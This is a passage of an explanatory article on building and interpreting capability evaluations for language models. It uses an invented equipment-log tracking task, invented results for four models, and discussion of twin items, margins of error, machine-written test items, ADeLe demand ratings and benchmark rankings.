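Each full item gets three partners. The first has the same changes in a short log without the unrelated entries. The second has the same long log, but with a question about a tool that never moves. The third is a twin of the full item, with one change altered so that the final room is different.

A model gets credit for a twin pair only if both answers are right. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) shows the effect of similar scoring on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 72% of the original questions correctly but was right on all four versions of a passage only 46% of the time. People scored 92% and 82%. Some drop is inevitable when several answers all have to be right.

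The suite must also vary an item's length separately from the difficulty of its steps. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amalgamation" for making an item harder by packing more into it. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it requires no more mathematical ability.

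The tester therefore uses all nine combinations of three lengths (4,000, 20,000 and 100,000 tokens) and three numbers of relevant changes (1, 4 and 16). Unrelated entries fill the log to the chosen length. A change is relevant only if it affects the answer, so a tool's earlier moves don't count once it is moved directly to a new room. Even at a fixed length, accuracy could fall with more changes because errors accumulate.

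A suite can make its tasks about moves and swaps public and keep tasks about other kinds of change secret. For example, one secret set of tasks could put a tool in a van and then move the van, while another could have a later entry correct an earlier one. These tasks become less secret as they are used, as with the ARC puzzles.

### Budgets, people and sample size

Every model gets the same output limit and no tools. The tester then tries to elicit better performance with ten other prompts and four times the output limit. The tester must choose the best prompt using items separate from those used for the final score, because the highest of ten scores is partly luck. A run with a code interpreter would also be useful, but it would test a different claim.

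Human results mainly show whether the items are clear. If several careful people give the same "wrong" answer, the item probably has a second reading. Most people should get the short versions, because a log of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words and takes roughly five hours to read. Mistakes on the long versions might only show that the readers were tired.

For a true success rate *p* and *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

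1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The 95% margin of error on an accuracy score is at most 4.9 percentage points with 400 items, but can be almost 10 with 100. Each item needs its own log, because whatever makes a log easy or hard would affect every question about it.

Pairing each item with its control makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a model solves 320 of 400 short logs and 280 of 400 matching long ones, a difference of 10 points. If the two sets of logs were unrelated, the margin of error would be about 6 points. With paired logs, if the model solved only the short version in 60 pairs and only the long version in 20, the margin would fall to 4.3 points, because the model had the same result on both versions in the other 320 pairs.

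### Reading the results

Here are invented results for four models, with 400 items in each row:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task: long log, 16 changes | 96% | 31% | 34% | 93% |
| Short log, same changes | 98% | 33% | 95% | 96% |
| Long log, tool that never moves | 99% | 97% | 38% | 98% |
| Full task and its twin both right | 93% | 12% | 14% | 41% |
| Secret kinds of change, long log | 94% | 29% | 33% | 47% |
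| Full task with best elicitation | 97% | 34% | 71% | 94% |

Model A's results support a lower bound. It does well on the full task, the twins and the secret kinds of change, and even its 94% on the secret kinds is above the claimed 90% by more than the margin of error. The company can conclude that A tracks clearly stated changes in logs like these, but it still doesn't know how A would handle the company's real log, which has misspelt names and missing entries.

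Allowing for the margin of error, Model B's results support an upper bound of about 39% on the share of these items it can solve without tools and with the prompts tried. Log length isn't the main problem, because B can find a fixed fact in a long log and fails almost as many items when the log is short. Better elicitation raises its score by only three points.

B may still be able to follow a change despite that bound. Suppose it scored 93% on short logs with one change and 75% with four. An error rate of 8% per change, plus some lucky guesses among the eight rooms, would produce roughly those scores and about 35% with 16 changes. B would then have the skill, but not reliably enough for long sequences.

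Model C's low score on the full task supports neither bound. C tracks 16 changes well in a short log, but often can't find even a fixed fact in a long one. Its score also more than doubles with better elicitation, so another prompt might raise it further. The tester has found that C has trouble with long texts, and should work on that problem before concluding anything about the most C can do.

Model D's high score doesn't support the claimed lower bound. With a 93% success rate and independent errors, D would get both twins right about 86% of the time, but it does so only 41% of the time. Something in the ordinary items probably lets it find the answer without following the changes, perhaps a regularity in the generator that the twins break. The tester should read D's wrong answers to identify the cause, then repair the generator and test all four models again.

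### Test items written by language models

A language model could write more natural logs than a program that uses fixed sentences. Gill and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and of DROP, a set of questions about quantities in a passage. The instructions given to human writers worked badly, so the team wrote new prompts, generated eight questions for each passage and filtered out the poor ones. In the final samples, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions met the guidelines. Researchers who compared human and machine-written changes to the CondaQA passages often preferred the machine's.

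The machine-written tests were generally easier, though. On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the machine-written questions. On CondaQA the gaps were smaller, and Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, ranking first of five at getting every version of a human-written passage right but last on the machine-written ones.

The change in ranking is weaker evidence than the gap in difficulty. Judging from the percentages, each version has only about 43 groups of passages, so chance could explain Llama's fall. The gap in difficulty may also be somewhat overstated, because the team removed machine-written questions on which people disagreed and doesn't seem to have filtered the originals the same way.

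*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that how well language models grade mathematical reasoning differs substantially between real students' work and synthetic solutions. Familiar style might explain part of the gap. For the equipment log, it is safer to have the program determine every change and use a language model only to vary the wording. People must then check a sample, because the second solving program may fail to parse the new sentences.

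### Isolating skills or rating demands

The equipment suite follows an older approach of building each test around one skill. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that learn from rewards. They wanted each experiment to be targeted, simple, challenging, scalable and fast enough to give results within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

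In one memory test, the agent sees a signal at the first step and has to act on it at the last. An agent called A2C did well with up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that. The cause was a training setting that carried information about errors back over only 30 steps, so the test had correctly located a real limit.

Another experiment tests exploration on a square grid. The agent moves down one row per step and gets a large reward only if it goes right every time, although each move right carries a small penalty. With 50 rows, an agent moving at random would succeed about once in a quadrillion attempts. Only one of the three agents tested, which was designed for efficient exploration, coped with large grids.

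Osband and colleagues compare these experiments to unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. If better exploration doesn't help an agent with a large problem, a quick run of the experiments might show that the agent fails to connect actions with rewards that come more than 20 steps later. That would suggest a possible cause, but the developer would still have to fix the weakness and see whether the agent improved on the large problem. *Zoology* made that kind of check when it repaired the recall task.

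Zhou and colleagues instead start with existing questions and rate what each one demands. Their ADeLe method has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and the volume of material. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. A tested model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. If a model has an ability of 2 in logic and a question demands 4, the method predicts that the model will fail because of the question's logical demands.

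The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark actually tests. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on many other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would succeed. They scored the classifiers by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the questions' text matched the classifiers on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on new ones.

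Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That number closely matches GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks in the 2025 paper, but that score is not the percentage of correct forecasts.

ADeLe is better for predicting success on varied questions, while a suite of isolated skills is better for finding why a model failed. A tester could also combine them by rating the equipment logs and their controls on ADeLe's scales, to check that each pair differs only in the intended demand. But the scales describe demands in terms that people understand, so they could miss something that is hard only for a model, such as how a number splits into tokens.

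### Rankings and diagnoses

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks can rank models well even when their scores mean little. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives an example based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, from noisy web data and trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. Accuracy on one such dataset doesn't carry over to another, but the designs ranked in the same order on both.

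Hardt is less confident about language models, because some have been trained more for a test than others. His remedy is to train every model on the same task material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this. Rankings on two sets of mathematics problems differed when the models were tested directly, but became much more consistent after each model had been adapted to the task through reinforcement learning. Another problem with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of current benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

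A stable ranking is enough for choosing between designs, but a diagnosis also requires scores that accurately reflect what the models can do. If half the equipment logs had no correct answer, every model's score would roughly halve and the order would stay the same, but a tester would be wrong to conclude that no model can track more than half of the changes. Averaging the six rows in the results table would put C above B and hide that the two fail for different reasons.

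Training every model first also means that the score shows how well a model can do after practice, which matters to a researcher comparing designs. The equipment company needs the score without practice if it plans to use the model without further training. Koyejo similarly argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use.

### Reporting a result

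A report should let a reader see what the claim covers and what evidence would defeat it. Bean and colleagues also suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item the tester skipped. For two of the invented models, the wording could be:

| Part | Upper bound for Model B | Lower bound for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Logs of 100,000 tokens with 16 relevant moves or swaps; one answer; no tools | The same, plus two secret kinds of change |
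| Elicitation | Ten extra prompts, with the best chosen on separate items, and four times the standard output limit; no further training | The standard prompt and output limit |
| Sample | 400 separate logs, one attempt each; 34% correct, with a margin of 5 points | 400 separate logs for each set, one attempt each; 96% correct on the public kinds and 94% on the secret ones, with margins of 2 points |
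| Claim | B solves at most about 39% of such logs under these conditions | A solves at least 90% of such logs under these conditions |
| What would overturn it | A reasonable prompt that raises B's score well above 39% on new logs, or a fault in the items or checker | A shortcut that explains A's answers, or a score clearly below 90% on new logs of the same kinds |
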